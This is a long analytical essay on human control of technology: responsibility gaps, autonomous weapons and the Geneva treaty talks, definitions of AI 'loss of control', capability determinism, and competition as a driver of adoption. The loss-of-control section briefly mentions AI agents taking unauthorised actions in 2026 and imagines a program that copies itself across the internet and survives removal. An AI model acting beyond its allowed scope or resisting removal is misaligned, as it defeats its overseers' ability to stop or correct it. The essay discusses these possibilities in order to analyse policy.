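Andreas Matthias argued in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004) that machines that learn will cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. In his view, we can justly hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had enough influence over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes the rules by which it operates. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can then predict everything it will do, so for some of the harm it causes, nobody had enough control to deserve blame. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps more generally as situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

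One reply is that people can have control through an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it crashes, but we blame her for drinking before she drove. Similarly, someone who puts a machine to work knowing that it is unpredictable has chosen to take a risk. Wood compares this to firing a gun blindly into the air. The shooter controls whether he fires but not where the bullets land.

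The reply counters much of Matthias's argument, because manufacturers can foresee the unpredictability he describes, even if they can't foresee the particular harm. But it doesn't cover every case. Engineers might test a machine thoroughly and reasonably judge the remaining risk small and worth taking, and the machine might still do damage that nobody had reason to expect. In that case nobody has done anything wrong, as when a tyre bursts just after a proper inspection. The victims might still receive compensation, because the law can make a manufacturer pay without proof of fault. Criminal punishment is harder to justify, because it usually requires knowledge or intention.

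### More control with less controlling

Di Nucci (2020) observes in *The Control Paradox* that people often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task, and then fear that the machine is taking control away from them. He had already argued in a 2016 GAEI guest post, *Are drones out of control?*, that this fear is usually mistaken, because delegating a task normally increases our control. His example was his bicycle, which was locked in the courtyard while he wrote. The lock protected it better than he could have by watching it, and he could get on with his work.

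In their earlier chapter, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio explain this by distinguishing control, a capacity, from controlling, an activity. A guard who watches the door of a bank all night while robbers break in from underneath is controlling but has no real control.

Automation can give people less control over the steps and more control over the result. Suppose a nurse who adjusts a drip by hand keeps the dose in the safe range 90 per cent of the time. With an electronic pump, the nurse makes fewer adjustments and the dose stays in range 99 per cent of the time. But if the nurse sets the pump to the wrong dose, it will deliver that dose just as reliably. Delegating to a machine increases control only while the machine is set to the right goal, or while someone can notice that it isn't and correct it.

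Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept limits of this kind. They prefer direct control where an automatic process may conflict with our general goals, or where outsiders might take it over. They also concede that people sometimes automate a task because of commercial pressure rather than because the machine does it better. That concession weakens Di Nucci's claim about what "normally" happens, since his main reason for it is that we delegate to whoever does the job best.

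In the GAEI post, Di Nucci's own objection to drones concerns how often governments use them. The Obama administration estimated that its strikes between 2009 and 2015, some of them by crewed aircraft, killed between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians. Other estimates of civilian deaths went as high as 800. Di Nucci believes that many of these people would have lived if the United States had not had armed drones, because sending troops would have been much harder politically. If so, drones may have given their operators better control over each strike while making presidents more likely to order one, though the presidents could still have refused.

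### A weapon that chooses among tanks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself after someone activates it. According to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), that person may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Wood discusses an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations and can distinguish tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or tractors. A commander might send it over farmland at night, when farmers are normally asleep, and set it to attack only tanks and switch itself off after an hour. She could not recall it once it was sent.

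In Wood's view, a commander who sets sensible limits like these has meaningful control, even though no one can control the weapon while it flies. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio say that a political leader who approves autonomous drones without a shut-down button may be responsible for them but no longer controls them. The two views conflict less than they seem to. Before the launch, the commander controls whether, where and when to attack, and what kind of target to attack. After the launch, she can neither stop the weapon nor steer it, but she is accountable for it throughout.

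Now suppose that a farmer flees the fighting on his tractor at two in the morning, and the weapon destroys it. The commander wanted to hit tanks, but the weapon detects heavy vehicles with powerful engines, much as the wolf program detects snow. On empty farmland at night, nearly all such vehicles are tanks, so her restrictions do part of the tracking. They are less secure than the separate lanes that keep pedestrians away from the driverless car, because darkness only makes tractors rare. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for reasonable reliability, not perfection. Whether the weapon meets that standard depends on how often farmers drive at night and how much danger to them is acceptable. How often they drive at night could change within hours in a war that is forcing people from their homes.

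The tracing condition is met if the commander knew about the tractors and understood that she would be answerable for hitting one. It is not met if the manufacturer knew but left it to the army to warn her, and the army told her only that the weapon was 95 per cent accurate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that many commanders could currently meet it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists six matters a general would have to consider before using such a weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with its software.

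Having a soldier approve each shot would help the farmer if the soldier could see a picture of the tractor, but not if he merely pressed a button whenever a light came on. Wood adds that a rule requiring human control of every individual attack would also forbid many existing anti-missile defences, which often fire without such control.

Whether the weapon gives the commander more or less control over the result depends on what she would otherwise have used. It probably gives her more control than shelling the whole field would, although she picks none of its targets. It gives her less control than a crew who could recognise a tractor would.

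In defending such weapons, Wood assumes that armies act in good faith and excludes weapons that keep learning while in use. Matthias was worried about machines that do keep learning, so Wood's argument leaves the responsibility gap open where it is most likely to occur.

### The talks in Geneva

The commander could refuse to launch the weapon, but her superiors could replace her. If her government refused to buy it, other governments still could. States have tried to control these weapons collectively through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule. At the 2021 review conference, Japan, the United States and other countries blocked any move towards binding rules (The Japan Times, 2021).

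A group of government experts then spent three years on the subject. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair told a meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Wood notes that by 2025 they had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", partly, it seems, because some states found the older phrase too political. Their 2025 draft still included something close to tracing, a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable and traceable to those responsible for using it.

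The next review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it and urged states to act on a call for negotiations that 163 of them had made in a UN committee the month before. The general laws of war still apply to these weapons, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants.

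The states that opposed binding rules could have accepted them but chose not to, so the deadlock doesn't show that autonomous weapons are beyond control. Under the consensus rule, however, any state can block an agreement, even if a majority supports it. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in the 1990s, though it would bind only the states that joined. The supporters can control which weapons they build themselves, but not, for now, which ones Russia or the United States builds.

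### "Loss of control" in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition is demanding, because control has not been lost if even one company can still shut the system down, however powerless everybody else is. It concerns the ability to stop or steer particular systems that are already running, so it doesn't cover the complaint that nobody can stop companies from developing AI. It also leaves open who is responsible for the result, since a developer might be entirely to blame for a system that nobody could stop.

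The anti-tank weapon also falls outside the definition, because it switches itself off after an hour. A gradual habit of leaving decisions to AI probably does too. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the report treats threats to human autonomy separately, among the systemic risks.

Other definitions are much looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared several and found no agreement on how capable a system must be or whether people could regain control. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control to include systems that behave contrary to their instructions or operate beyond their intended scope. Read literally, it would count a program that disobeys once, even if an engineer switches it off a minute later. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026, described in a later section, would satisfy the bill's definition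 far more easily than the report's.

Stix and colleagues propose three grades instead. *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, *bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The grades would help a government avoid treating every malfunction as a catastrophe. But they combine how bad an event is with how long it lasts, and a lasting event may do little harm. A program that copied itself across the internet for decades, did little damage and survived every attempt to remove it would have no obvious place among the three, although it would fit the International AI Safety Report's definition quite well.

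## Does everything that can be built get built?

The definitions of "loss of control" above all concern systems that already exist. Capability determinists think people never had a choice about building them. They claim that every feasible and important technology gets built, and that technologies then stay available. A feasible and important technology that people never built would count against the first claim, and one that they built and then lost would count against the second.

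### Bostrom's completion conjecture

The most careful claim about whether possible technologies get built is the technological completion conjecture. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...".

The conjecture is about capabilities, such as crossing an ocean in a day, which are more general than the technologies that provide them. If people had aeroplanes, they could neglect airships for ever without refuting it. The conjecture also sets no date. Bostrom allows that if history ran again, the Industrial Revolution might happen elsewhere or not at all, and he points out that people who obtain a capability need not use it. Someone can therefore accept the conjecture and reject outcome determinism.

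He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where people pour determines which piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Sand slides sideways from the piles, just as progress in one field makes work in neighbouring fields easier. Eventually even a tiny effort is enough to develop a technology that everyone had neglected.

Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so difficult that no amount of work would produce it. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even as other research continued, for example because of a permanent worldwide ban on it.

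Whether a ban can last for ever depends on how the risk of a breach changes over time. If the chance that somebody breaks it is 1 per cent every year, the chance of at least one breach after *n* years is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63 per cent after a century and over 99 per cent after five. But if the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the chance that anybody ever breaks the ban is only about 18 per cent. In Bostrom's sand analogy, the yearly chance rises instead, because costs fall. A ban could then last only if enforcement, or people's dislike of the technology, grew at least as fast as costs fell.

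### Mechanize's argument from the history of invention

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, go much further than Bostrom. They run Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work. They expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way" whatever anyone chooses now. They conclude that AI agents able to replace workers entirely are inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten them.

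Their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Engineers will join a controversial project more readily if they believe that others would otherwise complete it, so the company benefits if they believe this. Drago, who wrote the fullest reply, *Technocalvinism*, has an interest on the other side. He co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing the alternative he recommends, AI models that serve individual users. As with Altman's and Amodei's essays, these interests don't make either argument wrong.

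The essay's first premise is that inventions depend on earlier inventions, as Heilbroner argued, and also follow quickly once those exist. As evidence of speed, Barnett and colleagues cite inventions that two people made separately at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered how to extract aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought this was the normal pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining.

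These cases are good evidence that single inventors matter less than people think. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would have had the same process from Héroult in the same year. So an individual who refuses to invent something may delay it very little. But Hall and Héroult had learned much the same chemistry, and both lived in countries where cheap aluminium was in demand and inventors could profit from it. We can't infer from their simultaneous invention what would have happened if both countries had outlawed the work.

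The essay's AI example is weaker. Barnett and colleagues infer from NVIDIA's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained it. But NVIDIA's revenue depends on how many chips people order, and some people were ordering chips for AI, so the computing power existed partly because people were already pursuing the technology. Drago adds that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit whose donors expected no return. He thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That is a guess, but even if these decisions brought it only a few years closer, the timing depended on choices.

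### The wheel in Mexico

Barnett and colleagues argue that invention follows the same course everywhere, and support this by comparing societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed separately from his own for over 10,000 years but also had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. They compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and octopuses, which evolved separately into much the same camera-like form.

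Drago answers with the example of the wheel. People in ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull a cart. Drago replies that porters could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but did not use wheels. The llamas are weak evidence, because the Incas lived in the Andes, thousands of kilometres from the people who had wheels. The handcart argument is more convincing, because the Maya built a raised road that ran almost straight for more than sixty miles, and a handcart would probably have saved labour on it.

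Ancient Mexicans invented the wheel but didn't use it for transport. This is a good objection to the claim that similar societies develop the same technologies in the same way, but a weak one to capability determinism, because they did invent the wheel.

A fair comparison should also count differences. Barnett and colleagues list ways in which the Aztecs resembled the Spaniards, but they leave out iron tools and ocean-going ships, which the Aztecs lacked. Counting only the similarities would make almost any two societies seem to converge. A comparison of eyes should count differences too, because most animal species are insects, whose compound eyes are very unlike a camera.

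### Failed bans and awkward exceptions

The essay's next premise is that people cannot hold back a technology that offers large advantages and has no good substitute. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored printers but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classified strong encryption as a munition, but the restrictions collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet.

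In each case a government was trying to contain something that already existed. The examples therefore support the claim that technologies spread, but not the claim that people are bound to create them. The monarchs seem to have wanted to suppress certain books, not printing itself. And because all three examples were chosen because they failed, we can't use them to judge how often bans succeed.

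Barnett and colleagues regard nuclear weapons as the true test because these weapons are so much more powerful than the alternatives, and say that many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. "Many" is a strong word for the nine countries that have nuclear weapons today, and Germany, Japan and other rich countries that could build them have not. Some of these countries have a partial substitute, since an ally's nuclear weapons protect them.

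The essay explains the two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. Governments could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas do the same job at a similar price. Cloning people would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation. Both explanations are plausible. But cloning is a poor test for either side, because few people want to clone anyone and nobody has shown that it would be safe.

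But the explanations narrow the claim. The essay first claims that humanity will develop the same technologies whatever it chooses. It now claims only that humanity cannot forgo technologies that offer "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and that humanity can perhaps delay or regulate even those.

Drago objects that this position is unfalsifiable, because Mechanize can call a technology's advantage decisive if people develop it and too small if they don't. He is right about the essay as written, since Mechanize gives no measure of advantage that is independent of what people did. Someone could still test the claim by estimating a technology's advantage before looking at whether anyone pursued it.

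Drago's best counterexample to a fixed order of development is renewable energy. Wind and solar power could not compete with coal, so governments subsidised them until they could. He says that renewables now produce close to half of all electricity. The share is nearer a third, but his argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. The subsidies changed which source of power became cheap first, which could not have happened if the order were fixed, but they did not stop anyone from inventing a technology or burning fuel. Speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones, which Drago calls differential technological development, is compatible with Bostrom's conjecture.

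Drago also thinks that people who really believed in inevitability would not need to recruit anyone. This is less persuasive, because someone can be sure that a railway will reach her town and still pay to have it arrive sooner. By paying, though, she admits that people control when it arrives.

### Inventions that nobody made

Histories of technology mostly cover things that people made. Suppose that a hundred important technologies were feasible in 1900 and that people have built sixty of them since. A historian who studied those sixty would find that all of them were feasible and that several inventors had often been close to inventing the same one. She might well conclude that feasible technologies get built, because the other forty would have left her no patents, factories or museum pieces. Examples of simultaneous discovery can't correct this error, because they also come from the sixty.

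Abandoned plans leave some traces, such as rejected proposals and cancelled budgets, but organisations have little reason to publish them. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) study why organisations decide against developing AI systems or abandon them. They note that these decisions are rarely visible, and that research on responsible AI usually covers systems already in use.

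The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody might have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm that would mainly affect others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It adds eleven plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including the genetic engineering of humans and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Because the researchers searched for restraint, the list can show that restraint happens but not how often.

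A government can also appear to show restraint while secretly doing what others condemn. The best example in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* is Soviet research on biological weapons.

### Fifty years without geoengineering

Stratospheric aerosol injection would cool the Earth by spreading particles high in the atmosphere to reflect some sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its benefit to the world at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country acting alone might gain about $10 billion a year after costs.

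The idea dates from 1974, but for three decades scientists treated it as taboo and published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. The eminent atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than fifty a year. Researchers tried twice after 2010 to arrange an outdoor experiment, but by March 2023 neither experiment had gone ahead, and no country had tried to use the technology. Most climate scientists opposed the work, government funders seemed to follow their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposal.

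So for almost fifty years large countries did without something they could have afforded. But they may not have been very tempted. Most of the benefit would come around the middle of this century, when warming will be worse, so a government had little reason to act in 1990.

The technology might also work less well than the estimates assume. AI Impacts says that its risks are much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, and that governments hold back because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. If so, AI Impacts also has rather little evidence for its own claim about the risks. The delay in research is more striking than the delay in use, because small experiments are cheap and could have settled some of these doubts.

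### Vaccine trials that came too late

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers an experimental vaccine and then expose them to the disease, instead of waiting for them to catch it. Researchers have run such trials for dozens of diseases, including malaria and cholera. In 2020 some 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in one for COVID-19. The first COVID-19 challenge trial took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

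AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have given an answer in two months, instead of the four that ordinary trials took, if researchers had finished their preparations by July 2020. It spreads the United States' total losses from the pandemic evenly over 25 months, and concludes that ending the pandemic two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000 to 110,000 American lives. A second method, which compares deaths in the year before and the year after vaccines arrived, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved. Both methods assume that manufacturers could also have delivered the doses two months sooner.

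Some experts doubt that these trials were needed. The infectious disease specialist Kirsten Lyke told the magazine Undark that American researchers had been able to run ordinary trials with 30,000 to 40,000 people per vaccine. According to Undark's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, a challenge study published in 2022 had 36 volunteers, all young and healthy. Researchers can learn little from such a group about how a vaccine protects the old and the sick.

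Pfizer and Moderna had a financial reason to hurry, but in the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards must approve research on people. Congress created them in 1974 after scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Boards get blamed for approving harmful trials but get hardly any credit for approving successful ones, so their members have strong reason to be cautious. AI Impacts thinks the boards could resist so much pressure because the people who decide are not the people who profit.

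AI Impacts acknowledges the main doubt about its three cases, that nobody knows who could have collected the money. One of these technologies might have been worth a trillion dollars to the world but only ten billion to the company or government that developed it. So none of the three offered anyone the quick and overwhelming advantage that Mechanize's narrower claim requires. They show that a large benefit to the world is not enough to get a technology built promptly. AI Impacts expects developers to capture value from AI more easily than from nuclear power or geoengineering, which may make AI harder to resist.

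### Delay, restriction and abandonment

People often use "stopping" a technology to mean three different things, all of which happened in these cases. People *delay* a technology if they develop or use it later than they could have, *restrict* it if they allow it only in some places or for some purposes, and *abandon* it if they give it up for good even though they could continue.

| | What people did | Result so far |
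|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering with aerosols | Published little before 2006 and ran no outdoor experiment by March 2023 | Delay of research and use |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Ran the first one after regulators had approved several vaccines | Delay of months |
| Nuclear power | Italy banned it and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants, but other countries kept theirs | Restriction worldwide, abandonment in some countries |
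| Human cloning | Many countries outlawed it | Restriction, for about a generation |

A determinist can accept every row of the table. Bostrom's conjecture would be false only if everyone abandoned a technology permanently, and nobody can observe that, because someone might start again later. Barnett and colleagues also allow that delay and regulation may be possible.

But this makes determinism much less useful as a guide to action, since a delay may be all that anyone wanted. If engineers need fifteen years to make a technology safe, a ban that holds for twenty gives them enough time, even if it then collapses. The AI companies that paused some of their work in 2026, as the next section describes, also wanted to delay it rather than abandon it.

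Delaying a technology can also keep it expensive, which delays it further. The cost of nuclear plants at first fell by a roughly constant fraction each time total capacity doubled, as usually happens with a new technology. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition in the United States led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less about building them cheaply. AI Impacts gives this as one reason why nuclear power is still uncompetitive in many places.

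### Can people uninvent a technology?

People say "you can't uninvent it", most often about nuclear weapons, to mean that a technology stays available once it exists. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged this claim in a 1995 article on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people cannot fully write down, such as how to ride a bicycle. They interviewed weapons designers and found that the designers could not tell from equations and computer programs alone whether a new bomb would work. The designers also relied on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and from tests of earlier designs.

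The spread of the bomb fits this account. Los Alamos built the first bombs in a little over two years. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, and several British scientists had helped to design it at Los Alamos, yet both countries took longer. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb until August 1949, and Britain, which decided to build one in January 1947, did not test one until October 1952. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, humanity would in an important but limited sense have uninvented nuclear weapons. People could build them again, but they would have to rediscover some of the knowledge they needed.

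The dates alone don't prove that skill was the obstacle, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. And in the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no experience of bombs to design one from public information. They produced a credible design in about three years, though they did not have to build it. Uninventing the bomb would therefore probably delay a determined government by some years rather than make it give up the bomb, but that delay could matter a great deal in a crisis.

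Some older technologies were lost for much longer. Drago mentions Roman concrete and a Greek device from the second century BC that calculated the positions of heavenly bodies. Nobody matched the device's complexity until at least the fourteenth century AD. Such losses are less likely now that people keep so many copies of documents, but documents preserve only the knowledge that somebody managed to put into words.

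AI differs from the bomb in a way that favours the determinist. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the working system, not just instructions for building one. They do not need the tacit knowledge of the engineers who trained it. Anyone with suitable computers can run the copy, so a government trying to eliminate a published model would have to find every copy or control enough of the computers that could run it.

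Training a better model is more like building a bomb. It takes very large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and scarce engineers who know from experience how to keep a long training run from failing. According to Drago, Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another 500 million. If developers stopped training the largest models for twenty years, their chips would wear out and many of their engineers would retire. The copied models would remain, but anyone who wanted to build better ones would have to relearn much of the work.

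Cheaper computing would weaken this barrier even during a halt. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a million in ten years, and far more people could afford to train one. Inspectors would also find a halt harder to check than with nuclear power. AI Impacts observes that a data centre training an AI model may be difficult to tell apart from one updating a search engine. And if AI models learn to do the engineers' work, copied weights will also preserve some of the engineers' skill.

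### AI forecasts as views of history

Bostrom's conjecture covers only technologies that are possible. It does not establish whether artificial general intelligence is one of them, or how soon it might come. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that people answer such questions largely from their beliefs about history. They call people who expect continued AI development to change society profoundly *transformationalists*. Strong transformationalists consider this change certain, while weak ones, including Bostrom, consider it likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower progress, while strong sceptics think nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead.

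The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued for years about whether technological progress will level off. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but he thinks its successors rise faster, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis expects progress as a whole to level off too. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks much like an exponential one, so the same data can fit both views.

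People have made wrong forecasts with both kinds of curve. The historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In the early 2000s, Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to stop at around 72 per cent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, about 92 per cent of Americans were online.

Fisher and Severini go too far, though, in saying that such disputes do not depend on technical questions with scientific answers. Nobody can prove what AI will do in 2060, but researchers can check some of the arguments they report much sooner. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, argues that where success is hard to measure, models will learn from what people do and so will not outperform them. Researchers can test this prediction on each new model.

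Their other main point, that believing general AI is inevitable may help bring it about, is harder to dismiss. This is the self-fulfilling prophecy van de Poel described. A forecast that came true this way would be poor evidence for determinism, because the outcome would have depended on what people believed.

### "Can", "ought" and "will"

Immanuel Kant held that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. In the late 1960s the systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan complained in his essay "The Triumph of Technology: 'Can' Implies 'Ought'" that technological societies had reversed this principle. He thought planners had come to treat being able to do something as sufficient reason to do it, and so no longer asked what they wanted to achieve.

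Capability determinists make a different inference, that whatever can be built will be built. A town that could build a casino and ought to build a sewer may build neither. To predict what it will build, we need to know who has the money, what they want and who can stop them.

Arguing from "will" to "ought" is also a mistake. Everybody will die, but that doesn't make it acceptable to kill anyone. Barnett and colleagues mostly avoid this mistake because they defend full automation separately, citing the medical cures and abundance they expect from it. But they also say that the only real choice is between hastening automation and waiting for others to start it, and Drago accuses them of using inevitability to escape blame. If they are right that somebody else would automate the work a year later, they bring automation forward by only a year, but they are still responsible for what happens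 in that year and for anything that turns out differently because they acted first.

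## How competition can produce a result that nobody chose

Mechanize's founders say somebody else would automate the work if they didn't, and competition is the main reason they could be right. An employer may dislike a machine and still buy it, because she expects to go out of business if her rivals have it and she doesn't. If her rivals think the same way, they may all buy a machine that none of them wanted.

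### Free choices that converge

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that competition could produce many of the effects that determinists had attributed to technology itself. He called this theory *military-economic adaptationism*. States and firms choose their tools and methods for many reasons, including habit, religion and taste, but some choices make a state stronger or a firm richer. Those states and firms then conquer or outsell rivals that don't copy them in time. After some decades most of the survivors use the same technology, although each was free to decline it.

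Suppose ten families own cargo ships in 1870. Six switch to steam, and four keep their sails because they love them. If steam carries goods more cheaply, the four may all be out of business by 1900. Every remaining shipowner would then use steam, even though none of the four changed their minds.

The threat of defeat can be enough to make a country adopt a technology. In 1853 American warships sailed into Edo Bay, and their commander demanded that Japan open its ports. Japan's rulers had kept most foreigners out for over two centuries and had no navy that could resist. Within a few decades Japan had railways, modern warships and factories, and no foreign power had colonised it. Japan had managed without ocean-going warships until others threatened it with them, so the pressure to modernise came from its rivals as well as from the technology.

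Dafoe treats his theory as a special case of a broader one, *sociotechnical selectionism*, which allows for other pressures. If passengers avoid airlines that have had crashes, for example, competition favours safe aircraft.

Like Mechanize's claim about decisive advantages, the theory becomes circular if it defines a "useful" technology as whatever the survivors adopted. Testing the theory requires a measure of rivalry that doesn't depend on who adopted what.

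### Two centuries of rivalry between states

Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* (2021) reported such a test. They measured rivalry by how evenly power was spread among states. For each state, they averaged its shares of the world's population, city dwellers, soldiers, military spending, energy use, and iron and steel production. They used these averages to calculate a yearly concentration score, which would be 0 if all states were equally strong and 1 if one state had everything. Between 1820 and 2008 it ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. They expected more rivalry when the score was low, because a state will usually back down from a much stronger opponent but may fight an equal. There did tend to be more wars, more military disputes and more military spending in those years.

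Their technology data cover twenty inventions, including railways, telephones and tractors, in about 160 countries. They calculated the annual growth in use per person for each technology in each country. They stopped counting a technology once its use began to fall in the leading country, so that a switch from telegrams to telephones would not look like resistance to new technology. They then compared growth with concentration across 82,567 observations, allowing for war, civil war, democracy and each country's distance from others that used the technology.

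When concentration was one standard deviation (about 0.04) below its average, use grew by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. Over twenty years, use multiplies by almost 3 at the faster rate and by about 2.3 at the slower one. When Milner and Solstad left out televisions and cash machines, which would be of little help in a war, the link with rivalry became about 20 per cent stronger, as Dafoe's theory would lead us to expect.

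The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Every country shares the same concentration score in a given year, so the data contain only 188 values of it, one for each year. Anything else that changed across the world in the same years could explain part of the pattern. When Milner and Solstad repeated the analysis with 188 yearly averages, concentration alone accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation in the pace of adoption, but its estimated effect shrank by about a third once they allowed for the spread of democracy.

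Adoption might also have caused the changes in concentration, since energy and steel are partly measures of technology. Two further results make this less likely. The link remained when Milner and Solstad left energy and steel out of the score. Changes in concentration also helped predict later adoption, but not the other way round. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that prediction does not prove causation.

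The study found no link between concentration and the pace of invention for these twenty technologies. Rivalry may therefore help explain why countries adopt technologies that already exist, but the study provides no evidence that rivalry causes them to be invented.

Milner and Solstad illustrate the mechanism with Sweden's first railways. Parliament had debated and rejected state funding for more than 25 years, and private investors had failed to build a network. Then the Crimean War broke out in October 1853, and the next parliament voted for large public investment. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later became finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. People had known for decades that railways could move troops, but the war made that use urgent. By the early 1870s, railway building took almost 15 per cent of government revenue.

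The case is good evidence of the politicians' motives but poor evidence of the size of the effect. Concentration had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation since 1845. By Milner and Solstad's estimate, a fall of that size would speed up adoption by less than half a percentage point a year. Sweden had also refused to fund railways for a generation and remained independent, so the pressure was real but far from forcing Sweden to fund them.

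### A game with two players

A simple model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how competition can leave rivals with a result that neither wanted. Two companies each decide whether to adopt a risky technology, without knowing what the other will do. Each company gets a score, and higher is better. If both abstain, each gets 3. If both adopt, each gets 1, because both run the risks and neither gains an advantage. If only one adopts, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

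Each company does better by adopting, whatever the other does. If the other abstains, adopting brings 4 instead of 3, and if the other adopts, adopting brings 1 instead of 0. Game theorists say that adopting *dominates* abstaining. So both companies adopt and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both abstained. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Neither company has made a mistake, and it would not help if just one became more cautious and abstained, because that company would get 0.

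Now suppose a government fines every adopter. Adopting was better by 1 in both cases, so a fine of more than 1 makes abstaining better in both. If the fine deters everyone, nobody pays it. If the government catches only one adopter in ten, the fine has to be above 10, because companies will expect to pay only a tenth of it on average.

In a third version there is no fine, but a lone adopter gets only 2, perhaps because wary customers go to the other company. Each company now prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do. If the rival abstains, abstaining brings 3 instead of 2, and if the rival adopts, adopting still brings 1 instead of 0. It is therefore stable for both companies to abstain or for both to adopt, because neither can gain by changing alone.

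| | Original game | Fine of 1.5 for adopting | Lone adopter gets 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One adopts | 4 for the adopter, 0 for the other | 2.5 for the adopter, 0 for the other | 2 for the adopter, 0 for the other |
| Both adopt | 1 each | −0.5 each | 1 each |
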